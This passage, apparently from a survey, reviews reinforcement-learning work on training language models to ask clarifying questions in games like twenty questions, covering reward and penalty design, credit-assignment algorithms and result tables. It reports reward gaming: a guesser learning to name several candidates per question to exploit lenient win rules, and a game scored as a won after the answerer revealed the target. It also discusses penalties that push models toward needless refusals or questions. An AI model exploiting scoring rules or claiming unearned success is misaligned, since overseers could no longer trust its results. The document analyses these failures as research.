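In the version of twenty questions used by Auzina and colleagues, any question that mentions the target wins. If the word is "carrot", the guesser can win by asking whether it is a vegetable, such as a carrot, onion or potato. The trained guesser learned to do this regularly. The team calls this the best strategy under the rules, because one question tests the category and several common members of it at once.

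For the 16 animals used earlier, 8 of which are mammals, the question "Is it a mammal, such as an otter, a dog or a bear?" has three possible results. The guesser wins immediately if the target is one of those three, hears yes if it is one of the other five mammals, and hears no if it isn't a mammal. The expected gain is 1.48 bits, compared with 1 bit for "Is it a mammal?", and the guesser has made three guesses in one turn.

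In a real conversation, listing examples can help, as in "Which San Jose, the one in California or the one in Costa Rica?", but the assistant still has to wait for the answer. In the game, the guesser wins just by mentioning the right option, so part of its success may come from listing examples. LMRL-Gym's grammar rule would not count those as wins.

Auzina's team used stricter checks when it tested the guesser on guess my city. The guesser had to name the city explicitly, ask only one question per turn and propose only one city at a time. Customer service also had a check against multiple questions, but it did not always work. In one winning game, the guesser asked in a single turn whether the oil was low or dirty and whether the driver had changed it recently. Murder mystery had no additional checks. A wrong accusation did not end the game, and each case had at most five suspects, so a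 guesser with 20 turns could in principle accuse them one by one.

Tajwar and colleagues found that their answerer sometimes declared a win when the guesser had not succeeded. In one game of guess my city, the guesser suggested Santiago de Cuba. The answerer, GPT-4o-mini, replied that this was wrong and that the city was Camagüey. The guesser then called Camagüey a beautiful city that it should have guessed earlier, and the game counted this as a win. Although the guesser hadn't tricked the answerer, training on such a game would still reinforce everything the guesser had written before the win.

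They had added a second judge to catch false wins. At every turn, GPT-4o-mini checked in a separate conversation whether the guesser had really found the target, but it missed the Camagüey case. The published example of the judge's prompt includes the target and the guesser's latest message but not the answerer's replies, so the judge could detect that the guesser had named the city but not that the answerer had just revealed it.

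For twenty questions, a program also checked that every reply was "yes", "no" or "goal reached", and it discarded the game if the answerer failed to produce one of these in five attempts. This prevents long replies that give away the target, but a program can't restrict answers this way in the other three games.

Tajwar and colleagues manually checked 200 randomly chosen wins from the four games and found that three (1.5%) were false. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 4%. They checked only wins, so they would not have found games that the guesser lost unfairly. Such losses did occur, because GPT-4o-mini often treated Kiev and Kyiv as different cities. The team never saw the larger GPT-4o make that mistake or reveal the city, but they couldn't afford to use it throughout. Model fees for the whole project came to about $20,000 even with the cheaper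 answerer.

### Changing the answerer after training

A guesser could also learn habits that work only with the answerer it trained with. Auzina and colleagues tested this by having their 4-billion-parameter guesser play twenty questions with two other models. The table compares its success rate with that of the same model before reinforcement learning, when it had only imitated example games:

| Answerer | Before reinforcement learning | After | Difference in points |
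|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (used in training) | 13.3% | 35.7% | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5% | 31.2% | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.5% | 37.6% | 21.2 |

The guesser kept nearly all of its improvement with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the answerer and about three-fifths of it with Qwen3-235B, so most of what it learned was not specific to one answerer. The trained guesser with its original answerer scores 35.7% in this comparison but 33.7% in the paper's main results, so differences of two or three points mean little here.

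The team also turned off some extra software checks when it changed the answerer, which makes it harder to tell what caused the smaller improvement with Qwen3-235B. The new answerers apparently still followed the rule that any mention of the target wins, so a guesser that had learned to list examples could do the same with all three answerers.

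## Question budgets and turn penalties

A guesser with unlimited turns could find almost any target by naming one thing after another. To make good questions necessary, designers cap the number of turns, penalize each turn, or both. The size of the penalty also determines how sure the guesser should be before it answers, and too large a penalty can make a premature answer the best move.

### Four ways to limit asking

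The simplest limit is a question budget. In the game used by Tajwar and colleagues, the guesser has 20 turns to find the target and loses if it runs out. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, a win on turn 3 earns the same reward as a win on turn 20. The prompt also instructs the model to ask as few questions as possible and allows it to guess early if it is confident, but this instruction alone doesn't change the reward.

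A turn penalty does. It subtracts a small amount for every turn, and designers can add larger penalties for particular mistakes:

$$G=R-cT-aN_{\mathrm{rep}}-bN_{\mathrm{inv}}$$

G is the score for the whole game, R is the outcome reward, T is the number of turns and c is the penalty per turn. N_rep is the number of repeated questions and N_inv is the number of invalid messages, such as text that isn't a question. The turn penalty trains the guesser to finish sooner. The other two penalties apply to specific mistakes that the guesser would otherwise have to learn about from lost games.

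The fourth method uses no penalty. Developers collect many games, keep the shortest wins, and train the guesser to imitate them. Auzina and colleagues prepared their guesser this way before reinforcement learning. Gemini 2.0 Flash played 32 games with each of the 341 example words, and the researchers kept the shortest win for each word, including ties. This gave 562 games with 8,918 turns, so even the shortest wins averaged about 16 turns.

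Picking the shortest win also favours lucky guesses. Suppose a guesser starts every game by naming one of 16 animals at random. Over 32 games with the same target, it has an 87% chance of being right on the first turn at least once, and picking the shortest win would keep that game as an example of good play. With thousands of possible words, lucky first guesses are much rarer.

### How sure to be before answering

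Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer scores −1 and ends the episode, and each question costs c. If the guesser's best candidate has probability p, answering now gives an average of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If one question would settle the matter, asking it and then answering gives 1 − c. Asking is better when

$$1-c>2p-1,\quad\text{which means}\quad p<1-\frac{c}{2}$$

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses these rewards with c = 0.1 in a game about identifying a product in a shop, which puts the threshold at 95%. An assistant that is 95% sure the user means San Jose in Costa Rica therefore averages 0.9 whether it asks or guesses. If the two cities are equally likely, asking still gives 0.9, but guessing averages 0.

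| Cost of a question | Ask if confidence is below |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 50% |

If the penalty for asking a question is 0.01, the assistant should ask which San Jose the user means even when it is 99% sure, but if the penalty is above 1, it should pick one of the two cities at random.

Many questions make a right answer more likely but not certain. Such a question is worth asking for its immediate benefit if it raises the average chance of a right answer by more than c/2, which is five percentage points when c = 0.1.

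The threshold also depends on how many questions the guesser needs. If it takes k questions to become certain, asking them all gives a better average score than answering immediately when p is below 1 − kc/2. With 16 equally likely animals, the guesser can identify the right one with four questions that each halve the options. At a penalty of 0.1 per question, this gives a score of 0.6, while an immediate guess averages −0.875. At 0.5 per question, the score falls to −1, so the guesser does better to name an animal at random. Stopping partway doesn't help, because the first question only raises the chance of a right guess from 1/16 to 1/8. A penalty that is reasonable for a single clarifying question can therefore make it better to ask nothing in a longer game.

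Developers can also change the penalty for a wrong answer. At c = 0.1, scoring a wrong answer 0 instead of −1 lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 95% to 90%, while scoring it −3 raises the threshold to 97.5%. Raising this penalty makes the guesser more cautious without reducing the penalty for asking questions.

### When a wrong guess costs the same as a question

LMRL-Gym (Abdulhai et al.) gives a reward of 0 for the turn that names the target and −1 for every other turn, so a game of twenty questions scores between 0 and −20. A wrong guess scores −1, like any other question, and rules out one candidate, but doesn't end the game.

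The guesser loses one point for each question or wrong guess and none for a correct guess, so guessing is attractive when few candidates remain. Suppose the candidates are equally likely, the guesser can divide them however it likes with a yes-or-no question, and it has plenty of turns left. With two candidates, guessing immediately loses half a point on average, because the guess is right half the time and a wrong guess leaves only the right answer. Asking first always loses one point.

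With three candidates, a guess is wrong two-thirds of the time. It then costs one point and leaves the two-candidate position, which is worth −0.5, so the average is −1. A question costs one point and leaves two candidates two-thirds of the time, for an average of −1.33. The same reasoning gives the value V(n) of having n candidates left:

$$V(n)=\max\left\{\frac{n-1}{n}\bigl(V(n-1)-1\bigr),\;-1+\max_{1\le k<n}\left[\frac{k}{n}V(k)+\frac{n-k}{n}V(n-k)\right]\right\}$$

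The first expression is the value of guessing, the second is the value of asking a question that separates k candidates from the rest, and V(1) is 0.

| Candidates left | Chance that a guess is right | Average score if it guesses | Average score if it asks first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | −0.5 | −1 | guess |
| 3 | 33% | −1 | −1.33 | guess |
| 4 | 25% | −1.5 | −1.5 | equal |
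| 5 | 20% | −2 | −1.8 | ask |

Under this reward, the best move is to guess even with one-in-three confidence. With +1 for a correct guess, −1 for a wrong one, and a penalty of 0.1 per question, the same guess would average −0.33, while asking until certain would average 0.83.

An unclear request often has only two or three plausible readings, and LMRL-Gym's reward favours guessing when so few candidates remain. An assistant that carried this habit over would list flights to one San Jose and wait for the user to correct it. That may be fine if the user can dismiss a wrong list at a glance. It is worse if the assistant has already booked the flight, or if it keeps building on its wrong attempt, as the models tested by Laban and colleagues did. The game would have to deduct more than two points for a wrong guess, over twice what it deducts for a question, to make asking the better choice with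 both two and three candidates.

### What the turn penalty did for Auzina's guesser

Auzina and colleagues give 2.00 for a win and subtract 0.05 for each turn, 1.00 for a repeated question and 5.00 for an invalid output. They also add a reward for questions that raise the guesser's belief in the target. Without that addition or any mistakes, the two teams' scores for a whole game compare like this:

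| Result | LMRL-Gym | Auzina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Win on turn 5 | −4 | 1.75 |
| Win on turn 20 | −19 | 1.00 |
| Loss after 20 turns | −20 | −1.00 |

In LMRL-Gym, losing scores only one point less than winning on the last turn. In the other game, it scores two points less, which equals the penalty for 40 turns, so winning matters much more than speed. But a wrong guess still loses only the usual 0.05 points, so guessing between two or three remaining candidates is correct play there too.

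An invalid output receives the same penalty as 100 turns. Invalid outputs include gibberish and messages that ask several questions, since asking several at once would otherwise be an easy way to avoid the turn penalty. A single question that lists several examples, which the guesser learned to ask, is still valid.

The penalty for repetition depends on the answerer detecting it. In one game where the target was "honeycrisp", the trained guesser asked whether the fruit was a peach, plum or cherry, and the answer was no. Two turns later it included cherry in another list, and then it asked about cherries alone. The answerer replied "no" each time instead of "repeated". The last question was worded differently but could add no information, because the earlier answers had already ruled out cherries.

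Auzina's team compared training runs with different combinations of these rewards, and the full combination gave the highest success rate. Among the terms meant to stabilise training, the turn penalty made the most difference, although the team had added it mainly for efficiency. This may be because, when every attempt at a word succeeds, the outcome reward is the same for all of them and only the penalty favours the attempt with better questions. A faster guesser also wins more often, because each game is limited to 20 turns. The comparison measured success on the training words, so it doesn't show how much the penalty helps with new ones.

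It is also unclear exactly how the penalty worked. The team trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that plays the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If GRPO compares whole games, a five-turn win loses 0.25 and a 15-turn win loses 0.75, so the shorter game scores higher. But if it compares only what the guesser wrote on the same turn of each game, such as turn 4, every attempt loses the same 0.05, and subtracting the average cancels the penalty. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes this happening with its own deduction of 0.05 per turn, which has no effect on what the models learn about speaking. Its penalties of 0.10 for making an invalid request or leaving an answerable one waiting still work because they differ between attempts.

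Auzina's main method compares games turn by turn, so a constant penalty for each turn should cancel out among games that reach the same turn. The paper describes the penalty this way in one place, but elsewhere describes it as a penalty on the number of turns. A penalty on the number of turns would distinguish short games from long ones, as would counting finished games as zeros in the average.

Both the penalty and the belief reward shortened games. During training, the number of questions and the share of repeated ones fell faster when the belief reward was added than when the guesser received only the outcome reward and the penalties.

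### Raising the budget from 20 turns to 50

A guesser trained with a limit of 20 turns might learn a routine that is useless after turn 20. Auzina and colleagues tested this by giving their guessers 50 turns. The larger, 4-billion-parameter guesser kept improving well past the training limit. By turn 20, it had won 33.7% of its games, compared with 24.4% for a version trained without the belief reward. By turn 50, its lead had grown from about 9 percentage points to 26.

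Both versions had trained with the same limit and penalties, so these don't explain the growing lead. But the test shows that a model trained with a short budget can still use a longer one.

Choudhury and colleagues ran a similar test of BED-LLM, which involves no training. With Qwen2.5-72B and 50 turns, BED-LLM stayed ahead of the other methods throughout, but its lead shrank in later turns because most methods eventually found the easier targets. Auzina's small guessers played with a harder, open-ended set of nouns, which may be why the weaker one didn't catch up.

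### When the price is too high or too low

The best evidence about changing the limit comes from programming. In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems whose descriptions were ambiguous, contradictory or cut short. At each turn the model could ask a question or submit its code, and GPT-4o-mini answered the questions from the full description. The reward was the share of hidden tests the code passed.

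They set a budget for the average number of questions per problem and let training find the price that would enforce it. After each batch of conversations, the program updated the price λ:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+0.1(\bar q-d)\bigr)$$

Here d is the budget and q̄ is the average number of questions in the batch. With a budget of 0.5 and an average of 0.85, the penalty λ rises by 0.035. It falls when the average is below the budget. The method rescales rewards and question counts before combining them, so λ isn't directly comparable with c. Because the budget is an average, the model can ask two questions about one problem and none about another. GPT-4o-mini counted each question separately, so putting two in one message didn't lower the count.

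The researchers tried seven budgets from 0 to 2 and trained twice at three of them. They then tested the models on 417 other problems without enforcing the budget:

| Budget in training | Questions per problem | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | about 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.78 and 0.72 | 76.1% and 74.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.86 and 1.07 | 77.8% and 76.4% |

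With budgets of 0 and 0.25, the trained models did worse than the untrained one. The penalty for asking was so high that they went without information they needed, and the model with a budget of 0.25 still exceeded it, asking 0.42 questions per problem when tested. With budgets above 1.0, the penalty stayed near zero and accuracy stopped improving. A budget of 0.75 was the most useful, because the model asked fewer questions than before training and still passed more tests.

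One problem shows how fewer questions can be enough. Its description broke off after saying the program should return "the sum of squared". The untrained model asked what to do with an empty list, learned nothing useful and submitted the number 0. A model trained with a budget of 1.0 asked what the task was, learned that it had to round each number up before squaring it, and passed every test.

Better questions account for only part of the improvement, since training also made the model better at programming. On problems where it asked nothing, the model with a budget of 1.0 passed 81.1% of tests, compared with 73.7% for the untrained model, although the two didn't skip questions on the same problems. Results also varied between runs, and there were only 303 training problems. All the descriptions were defective, so the experiment couldn't test whether a low penalty for asking leads to needless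 questions about clear requests.

Stating the penalty for a question in the prompt has much less effect than including it in training. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), models that control a robot had to choose between acting and asking for help, as the stated penalty for asking rose from 1 to 10. None of the models adjusted its rate of asking to the penalty. Qwen asked in every episode at every penalty level, and Cosmos-Reason2 asked in 11% of episodes with one prompt wording and 89% with another.

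*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports a similar result for small open models. As the penalty for asking for help rose from 0.1 to 1.5 points, the rate of asking changed by between −6.6 and +2.4 percentage points. Models that maximised their expected score would have cut that rate by 15.8 to 100 percentage points. Gemma-4-E4B-it still asked for help on 90.3% of questions when doing so lost at least half a point. These models had not been trained on the stated penalties, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a penalty during training would do.

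Some developers reward questions instead of penalizing them. *When and What to Ask* (2026) gives 0.8 for a question that covers at least one missing item and 1.0 for one that covers them all. An off-target question scores −0.8, and a final answer before the last turn scores −2.0. On the last turn, a right answer scores 1.0, a wrong one −1.0 and another question −2.0. Before the last turn, even an off-target question scores better than a right answer, so the model scores best by waiting until the last turn to answer, however confident it is. This makes sense when the designer knows that the request is missing information, but on clear requests it would teach the model to ask unnecessary questions.

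A bonus can help if the model rarely asks questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) found that a model trained only on the outcome asked about 8.7% of ambiguous queries and 3.5% of clear ones. The full method adds a reward for useful questions and a bonus for correctly deciding whether to ask. Removing only the bonus made the model ask much less often and roughly doubled the share of its questions that failed. In many of these failures, the model wrote both the question and a plausible answer without waiting for the user, or just restated the query.

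A model can also overuse an unpenalized alternative to answering. *Abstain-R1* (2026) varied the penalty for declining to answer a question that had an answer. With no penalty, the model declined far too often and its accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply. A penalty of 1 gave higher accuracy and fewer needless refusals than a penalty of 0.5, and the model still handled unanswerable questions well. Like asking a question, declining lets a model avoid the risk of a wrong answer, but it may bring no new information.

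Whether a penalty helps also depends on whether the game already punishes wasted turns. *Dialogue Telemetry* (2026) tested penalizing agents when their questioning stalled. When stalling had no other consequence, the penalty made agents too cautious to explore, and they did better without it. But when stalling ended the episode, agents without the penalty failed to learn the task, even though they could observe the measure of stalling.

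## Algorithms that learn from the result of the whole game

A game of twenty questions ends in a single result, but the guesser may have asked twenty questions. The training algorithm has to divide credit for the result among them. Some newer methods score each question separately. Most early work used only the score of the whole game, and its algorithms differ mainly in how they spread that score over the questions.

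LMRL-Gym's sample game about the river shows the differences. The guesser asked whether the object was an animal, whether it was inanimate and whether it was found outside, then correctly guessed a river, for a total of −3 points. The second question added little, because an object that isn't an animal is usually inanimate, and the final guess was lucky.

One formula covers most of the algorithms. Training adjusts the model to increase

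$$\sum_t A_t\sum_i \log \pi(w_{t,i}\mid h_t,\,w_{t,1},\dots,w_{t,i-1})$$

Here h_t is the conversation before question t, w_{t,i} is the i-th word of that question, and π is the probability the model gives to that word. The weight A_t sets how strongly training reinforces the question. A positive weight makes the question more likely after the same conversation, and a negative weight makes it less likely.

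### Copying recorded games

Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, gives every question a weight of 1. From the river game, the model learns to open with "Is it an animal?", to follow a no with "Is it inanimate?", and to name a river two answers later. Imitation needs only recorded games, not rewards or an answerer. But the model copies bad play as readily as good, and the guesser in LMRL-Gym's recorded games of twenty questions lost most of them.

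Filtered imitation gives a weight of 1 to the questions in the best games and 0 to the rest. For twenty questions, Abdulhai and colleagues kept the top 10% of their 100,000 games. The average game scored −17.3, so the river game would easily qualify, and the model would learn the lucky guess along with the useful questions. The filter would also discard all 19 excellent questions from a game that ended with a bad guess.

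Keeping only won games can also leave gaps in the training data. In LMRL-Gym's chess task, a model trained on won games did worse than one trained on all games. It soon reached positions that rarely occur in won games, so it had few examples of what to do next.

### Predicting the rest of the score

Value-based methods also learn from lost games. They train the model to predict how many points are still to come, then favour the words it predicts will lead to more points.

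The Monte Carlo method takes its targets directly from the recorded games. In the river game, the targets for the four questions are −3, −2, −1 and 0, apart from a small discount. In a game that the guesser loses, the target for the first question is −20. "Is it an animal?" appears in many games, so the prediction for it ends up near the average of their results, and one lucky win barely changes it.

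The trained guesser starts with the imitation model's word probabilities and adjusts them, usually by this rule:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(w\mid h)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{imitation}}(w\mid h)\,e^{\beta Q(h,w)}$$

Q is the predicted score if the next word is w, and β sets the strength of the adjustment. With β = 16, LMRL-Gym's setting for this game, if one word's predicted score is 0.1 points higher than another's, the adjustment multiplies its probability relative to the other word by about five.

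These predictions assume that the rest of the game goes as it did in the recordings. Suppose a position has two equally common follow-up questions, one leading to −4 on average and the other to −14. The Monte Carlo value of the position is −9, even if the trained guesser would always choose the better follow-up.

ILQL, short for implicit language Q-learning, tries to correct this. Its target for a question is the immediate reward plus the predicted value of the next position, and it pulls that value towards the better follow-ups. In LMRL-Gym, a prediction that is too low counts with a weight of 0.7 and one that is too high with a weight of 0.3. In the example, the value v minimises

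$$0.7(-4-v)^2+0.3(-14-v)^2$$

which gives v = −7 instead of −9. A weight closer to 1 would bring it nearer to −4. ILQL can therefore combine a good opening from one lost game with a good ending from another.

The drawback is that each target depends on another prediction. If the predicted value of a position late in the game is too high, the error spreads back to the questions that lead there. ILQL makes a prediction for each word, so in a game of 20 questions with eight words each, an error can pass through 160 steps. The method also learns from a fixed set of recorded games, so it can't use new games to correct the error.

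### Learning from new games

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) needs an answerer that can reply during training. The guesser plays a batch of games, and at each stage an extra output of the model predicts the points still to come. The weight A_t is roughly the actual result minus this prediction.

Suppose the prediction before "Is it found outside?" is −13. The guesser then loses only one more point, so the question gets a weight of +12. Most of that weight came from the lucky guess about the river. Luck like this makes the weights in each batch noisy, so PPO limits how far one batch can change the probability of any word. After the update, PPO discards the games and collects new ones, because the old games no longer reflect how the guesser plays.

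Even with these limits, training can fail. In LMRL-Gym's maze task, performance sometimes rose and then collapsed, and Abdulhai's team could not explain why.

GRPO does without the learned prediction and compares each game with the others played for the same target:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}$$

If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, and the guesser plays "river" four times and wins once, every word in the winning game gets a weight of +1.73 and every word in the other three gets −0.58. The useless question about inanimate objects gets +1.73 if it was in the winning game, and an excellent question in a lost game gets −0.58. If all four games open with "Is it an animal?", the weights for that question add up to zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

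*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as rapidly becoming the standard for training agents, models that act over many steps. Its weakness grows with the length of the task. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of ways to assign credit, Zhang (2026) notes that a wrong action at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions that follow it.

*RAGEN* (2025) trains agents with a whole-game scoring method called StarPO. At each turn the model writes out its thoughts and then an action, and the score of the full episode reinforces both. Training repeatedly hit a failure the paper calls the Echo Trap, in which the rewards stop varying and the updates suddenly grow much larger. When every game in a group scores the same, GRPO has no score differences to learn from. A modified version, StarPO-S, filters the episodes, brings back a learned prediction and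 stabilises the updates. *RAGEN* also found that, without more detailed rewards, models hardly learned to reason and could settle on shallow strategies or invented thoughts.

### LMRL-Gym's scores

Abdulhai's team tested these methods, apart from GRPO, in 2023. The trained guessers were versions of GPT-2 medium.

| Method | Twenty questions, score | Average points | Guess my city, score | Average points |
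|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 57.1 | −16.0 | 30.0 | −17.0 |
| Filtered imitation | 77.1 | −14.6 | 48.0 | −15.2 |
| Monte Carlo | 87.1 | −13.9 | 88.0 | −11.2 |
| ILQL | 82.9 | −14.2 | 75.0 | −12.5 |
| PPO | 72.9 | −14.9 | 49.9 | −15.1 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 95.7 | −13.0 | 92.3 | −10.1 |

The scores are not win rates. According to the paper, 0 stands for the lowest possible result, 50 for the average recorded game and 100 for the maximum. For a guesser that averages G points, above the recorded average, the formula is

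$$\text{score}=50+50\times\frac{G-\text{recorded average}}{\text{maximum}-\text{recorded average}}$$

In twenty questions, the recorded average is −17.3 and the maximum is −12.6, so GPT-4's −13.0 gives 95.7.

But the formula doesn't reproduce most of the other scores. For example, it gives imitation 59 in guess my city, where the reported score is 30. The scores of the five trained guessers fit a different, linear scale almost exactly, running from −20 to −13 points in twenty questions and from −20 to −10 in guess my city. Both scales rank the methods in the same order, but the average points show the size of the gaps more reliably. The Monte Carlo method averaged about two points per game more than imitation in twenty questions and nearly six more in guess my city, through some mixture of faster wins and fewer losses.

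In principle, ILQL should have beaten the Monte Carlo method, because it can improve on the recorded play more than once. It did beat that method in mazes, text navigation and Wordle. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training a model's predictions on its own later predictions, as ILQL does, is harder to scale to complex language. The Monte Carlo method may also have benefited from the amount of data, since each target in twenty questions appeared in about 630 recorded games, enough to average out much of the luck.

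PPO had fewer than 100,000 new games to learn from and finished behind filtered imitation in twenty questions. When the guesser played new games and imitated its own best ones, it did worse than plain imitation of the recorded games, averaging −16.8 in twenty questions and −19.2 in guess my city.

Raters found the Monte Carlo model's conversations about as natural as GPT's, even though training for points could have made the model sound strange. Sixteen people rated samples from the two guessing games and a car-sales task for naturalness. The Monte Carlo model received a neutral score or better in 58.5% of its ratings, and GPT in 55.6%. The difference was not statistically significant.

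### ArCHer's two levels

PPO takes a lot of computation because it needs fresh games. In *ArCHer*, Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024) found that PPO improved steadily at twenty questions only with at least 1,024 new games per update. ILQL can reuse old games, but on one of their tasks it took more than ten days to train, while filtered imitation took less than one.

ArCHer divides the work between two models. The critic assigns a value to each complete question, and the actor writes the question word by word. The critic learns from two targets:

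$$Q(h,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma V(h'),\qquad V(h)\leftarrow \text{average of } Q(h,a) \text{ over the actor's questions}$$

Here a is a complete question, r is its immediate reward and h′ is the conversation after the answer. The weight for training the actor is A = Q − V, which measures how much better the question is than what the actor would usually ask.

In the river game, the critic might value the position before the third question at −13 and asking "Is it found outside?" at −11. The question then gets a weight of +2, compared with +12 under PPO, because the critic's values reflect many games rather than only the lucky one. The actor's training resembles ordinary training on single replies, with the critic's estimate in place of a human rating.

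The critic can still learn from old games because the answer to a question doesn't depend on which version of the guesser asked it. Working with whole questions also shortens the chain of predictions from perhaps 160 steps to 20. Zhou and colleagues prove that a word-by-word critic's error bound is larger by a factor of γ√L, where L is the maximum length of a question. For L = 64 words and γ = 0.95, the factor is 7.6. This is the worst case, so the usual difference may be smaller.

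In twenty questions, PPO needed more than 100,000 games to average just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. The paper bases its claim of a hundredfold saving in games on this comparison. But −17 is a low threshold, since plain imitation averaged −16.8 in the same paper's tests on recorded games. The ratio therefore describes how quickly the two methods start to improve. ArCHer also ended with higher scores than the other trained methods in twenty questions, guess my city and a shopping task.

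Training the actor seems to matter for that final result. In CHAI, an older method, a fixed model writes five questions and a critic picks one. CHAI improved faster than ArCHer at first but often ended lower, because it could never ask a better question than the best of the five.

The critic's estimates can also be wrong for questions that are rare in its training data. When ArCHer learned only from recorded games and followed the critic without restriction, its average score fell to −20, meaning it lost every game. A version that stayed close to the recorded questions averaged −14.1, compared with −15.4 for filtered imitation. The version that plays new games can discover and correct such mistakes.

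Most of these tests used GPT-2 with about 100 million parameters. Mistral 7B, which is about 70 times as large, learned much faster, but it played a version of the game with only ten possible words, which four yes-or-no questions are enough to tell apart. Zhou's team points out that ArCHer still needs thousands of games, whereas training with live users might provide only about 100.

### Storing values as word probabilities

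ILQL and similar methods attach a new, untrained output to the language model to predict the score. *Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) argues that this wastes the word probabilities the model has already learned. Its method stores the predicted scores in those probabilities instead.

Q-SFT first rescales the rewards so that their total lies between 0 and 1. It then trains the model on each recorded word, but gives that word a weight equal to its estimated value and spreads the remaining weight evenly over all other words. If the recorded player used a word 20% of the time and its value is 0.6, the model learns a probability of about 0.12. Dividing by 0.2, which comes from a separate imitation model, recovers the value of 0.6. The method uses this value to calculate the target for the previous word. During play, the guesser combines the two models with the same kind of adjustment as in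 the Monte Carlo method.

The target still depends on the model's own predictions, as in ILQL, but the training step resembles ordinary fine-tuning, which tends to be more stable. Hong and colleagues also prove that, for any word with more than a negligible value, the learned probability never exceeds the true value. This makes the model less likely to choose a word whose value it has overestimated.

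With GPT-2 medium, Q-SFT averaged −13.1 over 100 games of twenty questions, compared with −14.2 for ILQL and −17.3 for imitation. GPT-3.5 averaged −13.2 with prompting alone, a difference from Q-SFT too small to be meaningful over so few games. In another test using a tenth of the recorded games, Q-SFT clearly beat ILQL with larger versions of GPT-2, as expected if Q-SFT makes better use of the model's existing knowledge. The paper doesn't compare Q-SFT with the Monte Carlo method, which had already beaten ILQL in this game.

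### Sharing scores between similar questions

The same question can have many wordings, and most exact wordings occur only once. "Is it alive?" might appear in a game the guesser wins and "Is it a living thing?" in one it loses. Scored separately, one looks perfect and the other worthless. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ARIA*, group questions with similar meanings and give each one the group's average:

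$$A(h,a)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(h_t,a_t)\in S}\gamma^{\,T-t}R$$

S contains the questions similar to question a that follow a similar conversation. R is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, T is the last turn of the game, and γ reduces the reward for earlier questions. Both wordings about being alive would get about 0.5 here. Grouping means that a good question from a lost game can have a positive weight. Without it, every question in a lost game would have a weight of 0, so training would amount to imitating the wins.

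The groups must not be too broad. "Is it found outside?" and "Is it used outside?" look alike but divide the candidates differently, and averaging their rewards would hide which is better. ARIA therefore keeps splitting the groups until further splits barely change the rewards.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B in three rounds of 1,000 games, with GPT-4 as the answerer in both guessing games. They measured the win rate over 200 games:

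| Method | Twenty questions | Guess my city |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.5% | 13.5% |
| Imitation of wins | 27.5% | 5.5% |
| ArCHer | 26.0% | 10.0% |
| StarPO with GRPO | 27.5% | 10.5% |
| ARIA, first round | 28.0% | 29.0% |
| ARIA, third round | 34.5% | 36.0% |

The improvement in guess my city is far too large to be due to chance, but the seven-point gain in twenty questions could be, since it is only 14 more wins in 200 games.

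ArCHer's failure to improve on the untrained model is hard to reconcile with its earlier success. ArCHer may help less when the model already plays reasonably well, or it may need different settings for a model of this size. The table is stronger evidence that ARIA works than that ArCHer and GRPO do not.

### Imitation and PPO on separate test items

Zhang, Lu and Jaitly (2023), in *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games*, collected 500 things and 500 celebrities, used 300 of each for training, and kept the test items separate. GPT-3.5 answered the questions, with an error rate of about 3%. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 acted as the teacher and played one game for each of the 600 training items.

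The researchers trained two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model, to imitate either all of the teacher's games or only the wins. They then applied PPO to the models trained only on wins, using only the 300 things. A win in T turns scored 1 − 0.02 × max(T − 5, 0), so a win on turn 15 scored 0.8 and one on turn 20 scored 0.7.

| Training | 7B, things | 7B, celebrities | 13B, things | 13B, celebrities |
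|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 18% | 22% |
| Imitation of all games | 13% | 16% | 21% | 22% |
| Imitation of wins | 23% | 15% | 25% | 23% |
| Imitation of wins, then PPO | 26% | 16% | 27% | 26% |

The teacher won 28% of its games about things and 27% of those about celebrities. Training the smaller model to imitate only the winning games brought it most of the way to the teacher's level on things. PPO then added one to three percentage points. These averages come from five runs on the same 30 items, so a gain of three points means finding about one more item per run. The experiment supports filtered imitation much more strongly than PPO.

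PPO mostly made the models more reliable on items they already found occasionally. It seldom helped with new ones, because it can reinforce a win only after the guesser has managed one. Imitation also drew on the teacher's wins, and it did help with new items. After imitating GPT-3.5's wins, the larger Vicuna often found "Post-it Note" and "VR headset", which neither model had found reliably before.

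In this PPO run, the guesser got a small reward for every question answered yes, in addition to the reward for the final result. This could have taught it to ask questions whose answer was obviously yes, which provide no information. That doesn't seem to have happened, since the smaller model's average number of yes answers in games about things fell from 5.1 to 4.7 per game.

Another experiment shows how a whole-game score can penalise the wrong turn. Zhang and colleagues took GPT-4's games and had the 7B Vicuna write only the last turn. The average score fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with things and from 0.40 to 0.14 with celebrities. GPT-4's questions were unchanged, but GRPO with one score per game would penalise them whenever Vicuna's last turn lost the game. When GPT-4 instead wrote the last turn of Vicuna's games, the average score was only 0.08 with things and 0.06 with celebrities.

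### Why the rankings may not carry over

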